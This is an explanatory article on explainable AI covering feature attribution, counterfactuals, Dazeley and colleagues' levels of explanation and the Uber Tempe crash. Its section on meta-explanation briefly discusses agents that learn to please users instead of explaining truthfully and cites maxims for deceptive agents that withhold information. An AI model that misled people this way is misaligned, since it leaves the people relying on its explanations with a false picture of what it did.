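# Levels of explanation for AI systems, and what makes a conversational explanation human-aligned

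## What it means to explain an AI system's decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Someone might want to know why a lender's program turned down a loan application, or why an image classifier found a collapsed lung in a scan. Several answers may all be true. For the loan, an explanation could list the facts about the applicant that lowered the score, trace the computation that produced the score, or describe what would have to change for the loan to be approved. An applicant who wants to know what to change may not find the computation useful.

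Researchers have built schemes that sort explanations into levels. Some schemes sort them by what they refer to, such as the system's goals or its model of other people. A conversational explanation runs over several turns, and the listener's questions shape what comes next. A human-aligned explanation fits the way people ask for, select and take in explanations. A system can give human-aligned explanations without having good values.

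### Who explains what to whom

The party that gives an explanation is the explainer, and the person who receives it is the explainee. Miller (2018) uses both terms in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that applies findings from philosophy and psychology to AI. The explainer can be the system that made the decision, a person such as a loan officer, or a second program that probes the system from outside, as much XAI software does.

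"Explanation" can mean an activity or its product. Miller divides the activity into two processes. In the cognitive process, the explainer works out the causes of an event and picks a few to mention. In the social process, the explainer and explainee interact until the explainee knows enough to understand the causes. Suppose a loan officer reads a file, sees that income, debts and missed payments all counted, and settles on the missed payments. That is the cognitive process, and its product is the sentence "you missed two payments." The social process begins if the applicant answers that one of the two was the bank's own mistake, an exchange that a printed letter can't take part in. Miller criticized XAI researchers for relying mostly on their own intuition of what a good explanation is, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay person.

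Explanations also differ in how much of the system they cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example "Why did my loan get rejected?" and adds that the answer does not lead to an understanding of the whole system. A global explanation covers the whole model. The book's example is the set of equations epidemiologists use to simulate an epidemic, which anyone who has them can use to change the rates and see what follows. For machine learning, *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) lists typical global questions, such as which features matter most for a model's predictions in general.

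Anyone who has a global explanation can in principle work out any local one by running the case through the rule. This only helps if the rule is short enough to follow. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a credit model with such a rule, in a field where firms have a legal duty to explain refusals. The model's designers still added optional summaries for individual applicants. For example, a refused applicant might read that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose credit files had a similarly low average age.

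### What people have wanted explanations for

Explanation in AI started partly as a debugging aid. In the early 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues were building MYCIN, an expert system (a program that reasons with rules supplied by specialists) that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. A rule prompted each question MYCIN asked the physician, and Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed this rule in the programming language LISP. MYCIN's builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that the team then realised the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later changed RULE to WHY and added another command, HOW.

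Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session with these commands in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established, such as that the organism is rod-shaped, and then gives the rule: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY moves the explanation up a step, to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW moves it down, to the grounds for one of the listed facts. For one laboratory result, the program replies only that the physician reported it.

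A rule trace of this kind is accurate, because its text comes from the rules that the program used, but it could still be a poor explanation. MYCIN did not store the reasons why its rules were true, which was a serious gap for students, and it could not follow a dialogue, so users had to spell out each question in full. Its builders eventually listed five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion fits a little uneasily with the others, because a good persuader can also win people over to a wrong conclusion. The builders argued for including it because physicians carry the moral and legal responsibility for acting on the advice, and so must understand it and sometimes need persuading.

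*XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the term "XAI" to van Lent and colleagues, who used it in 2004 for technology that explained the behaviour of computer-controlled entities in simulation games. By the 2010s the most successful systems learned their own internal representations from data, so they had no written rules to print. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, planned a programme on this problem in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit.

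DARPA's explainable AI programme wanted end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI systems. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Its explanations are for people who depend on its output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its alerts to pursue, or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Their trust should be appropriate because an analyst who believes every false alarm trusts the system too much. Trust is an attitude, though, and it doesn't always match reliance, which means acting on a system's advice.

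Eleven teams worked on explainable models and on interfaces for presenting explanations, and another studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha insist that measuring an explanation's success requires experiments on people, not just an examination of the model. These experiments record whether users are satisfied, understand the system accurately, do the task better, and trust the system as much as it deserves. Turek reports in a DARPA slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that the 12,700 participants in the resulting user studies preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, still adopts DARPA's framing and treats calibrating users' trust as the primary goal.

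Midway through the programme, Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019) published *XAI*, a short overview of the field, in *Science Robotics*. They say the purpose of an XAI system is to make its behaviour more intelligible to humans. They extend the audience for explanations to developers looking for faults and policy-makers assessing fairness, and suggest that each group may prefer a different type of explanation. They also distinguish the full explanations provided by completely transparent models from partial ones that reveal only important pieces of the reasoning. Their open problems include whether to tailor explanations to particular users, and whether a system should explain its competence, including its blind spots, as well as its individual decisions. They acknowledge that the field had no common way to measure whether an XAI system is more intelligible than an ordinary one.

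In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 contributions and defined an explainable AI as one that produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. On this definition, a claim that a system is "explainable" is incomplete unless it names the audience.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* then published a special issue on explainable AI. In their call for papers, *Special Issue on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the guest editors described explainable AI as both a technical and a human problem, since humans ultimately need to understand the technology. They particularly wanted papers that combined AI research with an experiment on human behaviour. In *Special issue on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Miller, Hoffman and colleagues (2022)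 introduced the issue as a snapshot of the field in 2020 and 2021. The journal accepted 27 of 97 submissions, including technical work, user studies, surveys and philosophy.

The DARPA programme focused on people who work with an AI system. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, focus on people affected by a system that someone else runs, such as loan applicants. They want an explanation to help these people understand why the decision came out as it did, contest it if it is wrong, and see what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of this requires explaining the system's internal logic.

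### A loan model small enough to work by hand

A hypothetical lender scores each application using three facts: yearly income, debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) and the number of missed payments on record.

Score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 0.1 × (debt-to-income ratio in percentage points) − 1.5 × (missed payments)

The lender approves any application that scores 3 or more. One applicant has an income of 40,000, a ratio of 35% and 2 missed payments. The score is 8 − 3.5 − 3 = 1.5, so the lender refuses the application.

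The formula is a complete global explanation of this model. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The refused applicant may still want a more specific explanation, and there are two common ways to provide one.

### Sharing out the blame

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output, and it needs a point of comparison to do so. Shares read directly off the sum would be +8 for income, −3.5 for debts and −3 for missed payments, which makes income look like a great strength of this application even though the applicant earns less than most. A common choice of comparison is the average applicant, who at this lender has an income of 50,000, a ratio of 30% and 0.5 missed payments.

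| Input | Applicant | Points | Average applicant | Points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 | 8 | 50,000 | 10 | −2 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 35% | −3.5 | 30% | −3 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −2.25 |
| Score | | 1.5 | | 6.25 | −4.75 |

Each attribution is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For income that is 2 × (4 − 5) = −2. The three attributions add up to −4.75, which is the applicant's score of 1.5 minus the average score of 6.25. Lundberg and Lee derive this rule for linear models (models that multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results) as a special case of their method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The rule assumes that the inputs vary independently. That assumption is doubtful for a real lender's data, since income is itself part of the debt-to-income ratio.

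On this account the missed payments counted most against the applicant, with income close behind, but the ranking depends on the reference applicant. If the reference applicant instead also earns 40,000 but has a ratio of 20% and no missed payments, for a score of 6, then income gets a share of 0, debts get −1.5 and missed payments get −3. Low income is no longer a reason, although the model and the applicant are the same as before. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, regard both kinds of answer as valid relative to their reference points, because they answer different questions. They want researchers to report the reference point along with the numbers. An applicant would need it just as much, because "your income counted against you" means little to someone who doesn't know whom they were compared with.

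### Saying what would have had to differ

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to differ. The example that Wachter and colleagues give is a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Their definition holds every other variable constant. For the invented lender, three changes each lift the score to exactly 3:

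- one missed payment fewer, which gives 8 − 3.5 − 1.5;
- a debt-to-income ratio of 20%, which gives 8 − 2 − 3;
- an income of 47,500, which gives 9.5 − 3.5 − 3.

Combinations work too. An income of 43,750 together with a ratio of 27.5% also scores 3.

Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but there is no neutral way to compare one missed payment with 15 percentage points of debt ratio or 7,500 of income. The rise in income is the smallest change in proportion to the applicant's present figures, at about 19%, but it may be the hardest to achieve. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, so the first counterfactual explains the refusal but gives the applicant little to act on. Wachter and colleagues therefore often favour giving several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change.

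The clause about other variables also affects the income figure. If the applicant's income rises to 47,500 and the ratio stays at 35%, debt payments must have risen too, from 14,000 to 16,625. If payments stayed at 14,000, the ratio would fall as income rose, and an income of roughly 45,400 would be enough. The figure of 47,500 is correct under the formula, but as advice it somewhat overstates the income the applicant needs.

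Attributions and counterfactuals can suggest different conclusions even in a model this small. The debt ratio contributes by far the least to the gap between this applicant's score and the average applicant's, only −0.5, and lowering it to the average of 30% would leave the score at 2, still a refusal. Yet lowering it to 20% would be enough for approval, with no other changes. The attribution measures how far the applicant's debts are from the average, while the counterfactual measures how far they are from a value that would change the decision. Someone who took "debts: −0.5" to mean that the debts weren't worth reducing would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct explanation. The contrast in a why-question (why a refusal rather than an approval, or why this score rather than the average one) also begins to matter here.

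### Why a neural network needs approximation

This arithmetic relied on reading a fixed weight for each input. A neural network often has millions of weights, but none of them is the weight of income. The network passes its inputs through layers of units that combine them and then apply a non-linear function, so the effect of an extra 10,000 of income can depend on the applicant's debts and payment record.

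Sarpong and Commey use a small example to show what goes wrong. A model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, and each has a reference value of 0. Changing both inputs from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Changing the first input alone leaves the output at 0, and then changing the second raises it to 1, so the second seems responsible for the whole increase. In the opposite order, the first input gets all the credit.

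SHAP deals with this by means of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It takes every possible order in which the inputs could arrive, records how much the output changes when a given input joins those already present, and averages the changes:

Attribution of input i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs that arrive before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. In the multiplying model, each input gets one half. In the loan model, every input adds its points regardless of the others, so the order makes no difference and the average reduces to weight times distance.

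Calculating Shapley values exactly can take too much computation, because it requires the value of v for every possible set S, and d inputs have 2^d such sets. Three inputs make 8 sets, and twenty make more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty inputs, whereas a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, are one exception among complex models because their structure allows exact calculation in reasonable time. For neural networks in general, people use estimates.

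One way to get an estimate is to average over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP keeps random subsets of the inputs, replaces the rest with reference values, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as the attributions. This method needs no access to the network's internals. Their Deep SHAP uses these internals to pass contributions backwards through the layers, with some simplifying assumptions.

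More computing power reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't determine how v(S) should be defined. A network built for three inputs can't run on two, so to "remove" income the method has to substitute another value. It can draw incomes from the whole population, or only from people whose debts and payment record match the applicant's. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two choices give the same result only when the inputs are independent of each other. Drawing from the whole population may also create applicants unlike any in the data, and the attribution then depends partly on the network's outputs for them.

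Methods that make such choices differently give different answers in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the features in the same order. A lender that changed its explanation software could therefore send the same refused applicant a different main reason, even if the model and the score stayed the same.

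## Levels based on the system's goals and its model of other people

The attributions and counterfactuals for the refused loan all describe how a model turned its inputs into an output, and for a scoring formula there is little else to describe. A self-driving car's behaviour also depends on where it is heading and what it predicts other road users will do, so a list of the most important sensor readings could leave out what a passenger wanted to know.

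In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) propose grading explanations by how much of the system's intentionality they cover. Explanations at the lowest level mention only what the system perceived. Higher levels add, in order, the system's goals, its model of what other people think and want, and its model of what those people expect of it.

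### The five levels

Dazeley and colleagues call the system that makes the decision the agent, and they call the people, animals and machines around it actors. Their definitions, lightly reworded, are these:

- A zero-order or *reactive* explanation accounts for the agent's reaction to the inputs it perceives at that moment.
- A first-order or *disposition* explanation gives the internal disposition, towards the environment and other actors, that motivated the decision. This includes goals, beliefs, memories of past events and simulated emotions.
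- A second-order or *social* explanation accounts for a decision by the agent's awareness of, or belief about, mental states, whether its own or those of other actors.
- An Nth-order or *cultural* explanation accounts for a decision by what the agent has determined that other actors expect of it culturally, separately from its primary objective.
- A *meta-explanation*, which they also call reflective, details the process and factors that generated, inferred or selected an explanation.

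The first four levels form a pyramid, each building on those below, and meta-explanation runs alongside them all. Suppose a robot takes the long way round a room because a vase stands in a narrow part of the direct route. A reactive explanation would be that the robot detected a vase. That won't explain the detour to someone who doesn't know that the robot also aims to avoid damage, so a disposition explanation adds that aim.

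A social explanation connects what a system did to its prediction about another person, such as that a car slowed down because a pedestrian seemed intent on crossing. If software only highlights the pixels that led the car to classify the pedestrian as about to cross, Dazeley and colleagues call the explanation reactive, because it explains the prediction but not why the car slowed down. Their example of a cultural explanation is an agent that holds a door open because the person behind would expect it to.

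In 2021 they judged that the vast majority of XAI research was at the reactive level. The loan explanations, including the counterfactuals, are also at that level. They call such explanations narrow. The alternative, which they call Broad-XAI, is research that combines interpretations from several algorithms into one coherent explanation of an agent's behaviour. If a robot recognises objects with a neural network and switches between goals by another mechanism, a broad explanation would have to cover both what the network recognised and which goal was active.

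### Vervet monkeys and the Merkwelt

The levels come from cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds through behaviour. If a vervet monkey automatically raises the alarm when it sees a snake, it has no motive for the call and its intentionality is zero-order. A monkey that heads for a colourful patch in the trees because it wants sweet fruit has first-order intentionality, since its behaviour makes little sense without the desire. If a zoo monkey sees a keeper carrying a bucket and concludes that the keeper intends to feed it, its intentionality would be second-order. Ethologists disagree about such cases, because the monkey may only be predicting what the keeper will do next.

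Higher orders of intentionality add more layers of beliefs about other people's beliefs. Two people walking towards each other in a shopping centre show third-order intentionality when each steps aside and expects the other to be counting on it. Dazeley and colleagues note that Australians step to the left, so an Australian who does this in the United States, where people step to the right, may cause a collision. An attempt to change what somebody believes is fourth-order. Because the layers can continue indefinitely, Dazeley and colleagues group everything from the third order up into a single Nth level.

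The philosopher Dennett (1983), in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, recommended this kind of vocabulary to ethologists as an "interim descriptive method". It let them describe what an animal wants and believes without committing too early to a model of how its brain processes information. A monkey's alarm call could be a reflex, an attempt to make other monkeys run, or an attempt to make them believe there is a snake. The sound is the same in each case, so an observer has to look at what the monkey does in other circumstances to tell which it is.

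Dazeley and colleagues take a second term, *Merkwelt*, from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the world as a species perceives it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later suggested that each robot has its own Merkwelt because it has its own sensors. Dazeley and colleagues extend the term to an agent's internal motivations, meaning the goals, beliefs and desires that result from its memory, sub-goals and settings. In their usage, two cars with identical sensors on the same stretch of road have different Merkwelten if only one needs to take the next exit.

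### The car that did not give way

Dazeley and colleagues' running example is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road. They list answers that a car in such a situation might give when asked why it didn't give way, and they note that they are not diagnosing the actual accident.

| Level | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Reactive | The system did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. |
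| Disposition | It was motivated to stay in the right lane because its exit was approaching. |
| Social | It believed that the person was giving way. |
| Cultural | It believed that it had the right of way and that the person would expect it to continue. |
| Meta-explanation | An account of how it concluded that the person was giving way, and of why it chose this explanation. |

These answers can't all be true of one event, because a car that never recognised a person can't have believed that the person was giving way. When Dazeley and colleagues later merge the answers into a single sentence, they change the reactive one so that the system did perceive the pedestrian, as the social and cultural answers both presuppose. They see this presupposition as an advantage, since the listener can infer from the cultural answer that the car had detected someone. A false cultural answer would therefore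 also mislead the listener about what the car perceived.

The levels fit the real crash well. It happened on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, according to the official US investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) reports that the investigators found the car's radar first detected Elaine Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact. The system initially classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross its path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds that 1.2 seconds before the crash, the system identified her as a bicycle moving into its path, too late to brake safely.

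This explanation is reactive so far, but the investigators also found a fault in the system's model of other people. Streetsblog (2019) quotes their finding that the system did not correctly predict Herzberg's goal because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Its design did not allow for jaywalkers. The two faults were connected, since each change of classification also disrupted the prediction of her path. A reactive answer and a social answer would each have explained part of the failure. An answer saying that the car believed she was giving way would have been made up, because its software did not represent a person who might or might not give way at that spot.

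Some of the most important causes were outside the software. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Dazeley and colleagues allow for ordinary faults such as a mechanical failure or a wrong setting, but their levels cover only how the agent itself reached a decision. An investigator who had all five kinds of explanation for the car's behavior would still not learn why Uber had built it without a provision for jaywalkers.

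### Building the levels up from the machine

Miller urged researchers to base AI explanations on what philosophers and psychologists know about human explanations. According to Dazeley and colleagues, he thought the levels of explanation should come from those theories too, but they disagree with him on this point. One candidate for the levels was the textbook scheme in psychology, which explains a person's behaviour by social and cultural influences, individual psychology and biology. People usually start with the social influences and go down to the others when they need to.

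Dazeley and colleagues object that AI systems make decisions mainly from data rather than through a socially focused process like this. A scheme that begins with social influences might therefore lead a designer to explain something the system doesn't have. Dazeley and colleagues prefer to begin with perception and the reaction to it, and to add a level only when the system does the corresponding kind of processing.

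"Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations" illustrates these levels with a four-component architecture. Perception extracts features from the environment, the Merkwelt model holds the agent's motivations, the actor's model predicts what each of the other actors will do, and the behaviour model picks an action. Each higher level explains how one component influenced another. A disposition explanation covers how the Merkwelt model influenced behaviour, a social explanation covers how the actor's model influenced behaviour, and a cultural explanation covers how a prediction about another actor changed the agent's own motivations. The paper acknowledges that this is not necessarily a common design.

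This is a good argument against crediting a program with a culture it lacks, but a weaker one for these particular levels. People describe each other in terms of belief, desire and belief about another's belief, and ethologists borrowed these terms for animals. The terms match a machine's processing if its builders gave it separate components for these things. A single large network that maps camera images straight to steering may have no such divisions, in which case the levels are taken from human psychology just as much as the textbook scheme would have been.

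The dispute also matters less in practice. Dazeley and colleagues match the human levels to their own, so a question about social influences gets a social or cultural answer and a question about personal motives gets a disposition answer. In the conversations they imagine, the agent starts at the highest level that applies and works down, much as people do.

### A causal map for reinforcement learning

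A companion paper applies the levels to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step *t*, the agent observes a state *s*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ, receives a reward *R*ₜ₊₁ and enters a new state *s*ₜ₊₁. Because the action helps bring about the new state, a run of steps forms a causal chain that an explanation can follow, unlike the separate decisions of a classifier that handles each image on its own.

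Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, build their Causal XRL Framework (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning) on a model by the psychologists Böhm and Pfister, who studied the causes people cite when they explain behaviour. Someone with a scratched hand might say that they are clumsy, tripped, feared an injury and reached out to break the fall, or might just say "I tripped" and let the listener fill in the rest. The framework keeps the seven categories of Böhm and Pfister's model and renames several of them to suit a machine. Here they are with the vase-avoiding robot, whose story needs a few extra details:

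| Category | Level | The robot and the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Zero-order | A vase stands in the narrow part of the direct route. |
| Expectation | Nth-order | The household expects the robot not to break things. |
| Disposition | First-order | The risk has passed a safety threshold, so caution takes priority. |
| Goal | First-order | Cross the room without causing damage. |
| Action | Zero-order | Take the long way round. |
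| Event | Second-order | Someone steps into the robot's path. |
| Outcome | The thing to explain | The robot arrives late and the vase is intact. |

An agent's perceptions and expectations shape its disposition, which affects its choice of goal. The goal leads to an action, which produces the outcome. An event can change the outcome directly, or it can change the agent's disposition and so its later actions. An explanation may trace this whole path or, like "I tripped", only part of it.

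An agent with one fixed goal needs only a simplified version, in which perception leads to action and action to outcome. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz found that this version covered most research on explaining reinforcement learning at the time. They consider it fairly pointless to explain the choice of a goal when there is only one. Without a model of its environment, such an agent has in effect learned a habit. Explanations that cite goals become informative when the agent has to balance several objectives.

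A little arithmetic shows what a disposition explanation can add in that case. Suppose the direct route takes 10 seconds with a 20% risk of breaking the vase, and the long route takes 18 seconds with a 1% risk. The robot picks the route with the lower cost:

Cost = seconds taken + *w* × probability of a breakage

The weight *w* is the delay, in seconds, that the robot would accept to prevent a breakage that was otherwise certain. With *w* = 100, the direct route costs 10 + 20 = 30 and the long route costs 18 + 1 = 19, so the robot goes round. With *w* = 20, the costs are 14 and 18.2, so it goes straight through. The costs are equal when 0.19*w* = 8, which gives a *w* of about 42. An engineer can therefore check the statement that the robot took the detour to avoid damage, by confirming that *w* is above 42 and that the robot would have gone straight through with a *w* below that. A reactive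 explanation that mentioned only the vase would have been the same for both robots, although only the one with *w* = 100 made a detour.

The mapping is less convincing for events. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz assign them to the social level because the agent has to predict what other actors will do. But their examples of events include wheel slippage, which doesn't involve another actor's mental states, so "my wheel slipped" can't be a social explanation by the definition in the earlier paper. The framework's structure is also based on how people explain behaviour, which brings it closer to Miller's advice than one would expect from the argument for building upwards from the machine.

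### Three hard cases

Dazeley and colleagues consider it relatively meaningless to ask an image classifier what it wanted when it labelled a photograph "hat", because the classifier has no motivation beyond the general one of making a prediction. It can only give reactive explanations, such as marking where in the image it found the hat. They also write in the same paper that every AI system has an implicit set of motivations, which its engineers supplied through the training examples or the reward. The two claims are compatible, because the classifier's training objective was the same for every photograph and so can't explain why this one was labelled "hat" and another "scarf".

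In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. David Silver of DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, reportedly had no insight into the move until he examined the program's calculations. Dazeley and colleagues discuss the case under cultural explanation because AlphaGo searched through sequences of its opponent's likely replies.

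Dazeley and colleagues define a cultural explanation as one that cites what others expect of the agent, separately from its primary objective. Move 37 doesn't fit that definition, because it served the primary objective, winning, and hardly anyone expected it. Even the social level is doubtful. Dazeley and colleagues say that a system which models only behaviour can report what it expected an actor to do but can't explain why, and AlphaGo could search over replies without modelling what Lee was thinking. Its calculations clearly support, at most, an account of the position, the replies it considered and the values it gave to the resulting positions, with winning as a constant goal. Such an explanation might be very hard to follow, but that wouldn't put it at a higher level.

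One of their examples of a social explanation is that an assistant moved a meeting because it believed the user would not want to get up early after watching a late football game. Suppose the assistant is a language model acting as an agent, and its prompt contains the line "If the user has a late event, move any meeting before 9 to after 10." It finds a late game in the calendar and moves an 8 o'clock meeting to 10:30.

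The line in the prompt is part of the input, so an explanation that cites it is reactive. The line also sets an aim, and Dazeley and colleagues allow an agent's aims to be predefined, so the explanation could equally be a disposition one. If the user's employer wrote the line as office policy, it states what others expect of the assistant, and the explanation sounds cultural. The explanation about a tired user is social and the friendliest of the four, but nothing so far shows that the model inferred that the user was tired.

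An experimenter could delete the line and run the assistant again with the same calendar. If the meeting now stays at 8, the instruction caused the move, and "your settings told me to" is the better explanation. If the meeting still moves, and also moves after a late flight but not after a late reminder to put the bins out, it becomes more plausible that the assistant draws on some model of the user. The assistant's own statement that it was thinking of the user's sleep would not be enough to decide between these explanations, because experiments have found that language models' accounts of themselves are not always accurate.

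### Whether people need every level

Dazeley and colleagues propose that people need explanations to include all these kinds of information before they accept and trust a decision. They argue for this from the literature on human explanation and report no experiment of their own. Parts of their paper support a more modest claim. They accept that reactive and disposition explanations are enough for a robot vacuum cleaner or an automated packing facility. They also advise against giving all the levels at once, because people prefer explanations with few causes.

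Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz cite one relevant experiment, Anderson's study of 124 non-experts. Participants who received explanations of both an agent's perception and its behaviour had significantly better mental models of the agent than those who received one kind or neither, but the combination also placed a disproportionately high cognitive load on them. This is some evidence that different explanations complement each other. It provides little evidence about the higher levels, because the framework classes both perception and action as zero-order. The results also concern understanding, which doesn't always lead to acceptance.

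People accept some machine outputs without an explanation. Keenan and Sokol (2023) point out in *Mind the Gap!* that doctors don't normally question blood test results, because the manufacturer, the certifying body and the technician who inspects the machine have taken on responsibility for the machine's reliability. They also describe Sepsis Watch, a hospital prediction tool. Doctors wanted to understand the causes behind its predictions, but the model was "totally uninterpretable", so its developers focused on showing that it worked within the hospital's existing relationships.

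Acceptance is also a strange goal for an explanation, because a complete and honest explanation of the Tempe car should have persuaded people to take it off the road. The car's classifications were unstable, and it had no provision for jaywalkers. A weaker requirement avoids these objections. If a goal or a prediction about somebody changed a decision, the system should be able to report it to a person who asks. This gives designers a reason to record those goals and predictions, without assuming what everyone needs to hear.

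### Whether the car believes anything

Saying that a car believed a person was giving way attributes a belief to the car. Dazeley and colleagues define a belief broadly, as a predefined or learned "truth" about the environment, such as the predicted position of an object that the agent can no longer perceive. Many robots have beliefs in this sense, whether or not they have subjective experience.

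Attributing beliefs and goals to an AI system is easiest to defend for BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents, whose programmers store beliefs and goals as explicit entries. Harbers and colleagues built BDI agents that logged their past mental states alongside their actions. When such an agent explains that it opened a door because it believed someone was outside, that belief is an entry in the log. A deep neural network keeps no such entry, and engineers who look for one may find only patterns of activity that themselves need interpretation.

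Research on animals provides a way to test attributions of belief without examining a system's internals. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that attributions of mental states are essentially explanatory, and that nothing would justify them if they did not explain behaviour. He adds that researchers have to study whole classes of sensory input, because a single episode is uninterpretable. By that standard, an engineer can't infer a car's belief from one crash, but could run the car through hundreds of simulated encounters and vary whether the pedestrian stops at the kerb, keeps walking or waves the car on. If the car goes ahead when, and only when, the pedestrian seems to be yielding, over a wide range of roads and speeds, then "it believed she was giving way" helps explain its behaviour. If it goes ahead whatever the pedestrian does, attributing that belief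 to the car doesn't explain why it went ahead.

Some arguments that animals have beliefs are harder to apply to AI systems. *Attributing Intentional States to Animals* defends such attributions partly by arguing that natural selection operates on the intentional properties of organisms, so a full evolutionary account has to mention them. The car's software did not evolve by natural selection, and an argument that training plays the same role would need its own support.

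The scheme draws on Dennett's vocabulary, which appealed to ethologists because it did not commit them to a view of the animal's internal mechanisms. Dazeley and colleagues, however, chose their levels because they are supposed to match the system's internal mechanisms. Their social explanation therefore claims that a model of the other person influenced the decision. This is a stronger claim than an ethologist would make, but engineers can test it by altering that model, if the system has one they can locate.

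### Whether a meta-explanation is truthful

Dazeley and colleagues ask why people should trust an agent's explanation if they can't trust its decision, a question they say XAI research generally avoids. An agent whose reward depends on pleasing its user may learn to put satisfying the user ahead of telling the truth in its explanations. A company's negotiating agent may have to hide its objective from a customer. Dazeley and colleagues cite maxims for dishonest agents by Sakama and colleagues, one of which is that an agent shouldn't lie if it can reach its objective by withholding information. An honest explanation can also mislead because of what it leaves out to stay short.

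They propose meta-explanation as a remedy and define it as purely an interpretation of the process that formed the explanation. They reason that this disconnects it from the agent's learning, memory and reward, so there would be no incentive for it to please anyone. They conclude that it can be seen as a truthful reflection of the agent's behaviour.

This works in some systems, as it did for MYCIN's rule traces. A car could also log its candidate explanations, the one it selected and the criterion it used, and nobody would need to reward the log for sounding good. But an accurate record of how the car chose the sentence "I believed she was giving way" would not show that this belief had affected the steering.

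The argument fails because having no incentive to deceive doesn't make a system truthful. Dazeley and colleagues base meta-explanations on the methods of interpretable machine learning, which include the feature attributions that disagreed in the comparison by Krishna and colleagues. Those methods weren't designed to please anyone, but their approximations still differed. A language model's meta-explanation may not even be separate from learning. If the same trained network writes the decision, the explanation and the account of how it arrived at the explanation, then training has shaped all three.

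Length is also a problem for meta-explanations. Keenan and Sokol observe that a transcript of the steps a system took would be too complex to inform anyone. A full trace of the explanation process has the same problem, and a shortened one leaves things out, which is one of the problems meta-explanation was meant to solve. Dazeley and colleagues accept that a meta-explanation may be harder to understand than an ordinary explanation, and that an organisation with something to hide is unlikely to provide one. They think governments may have to compel companies to do so, and suspect that some governments would be just as reluctant about their own systems.

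### The levels in a theory of communication

Keenan and Sokol apply the scheme within the theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in which society consists of communication, and people's minds and computers are part of its environment. Each act of communication combines a selection of information, an utterance that gives it a form, and an understanding by whoever observes it. In XAI, the information is what the explainer selects about a model's operation, and the utterance is the chart, sentence or dialogue that presents it. Understanding depends on the explainee and on the institution in which that person works. For example, a doctor reads a risk score within a hospital's protocols, while a court would use the same score to answer different questions.

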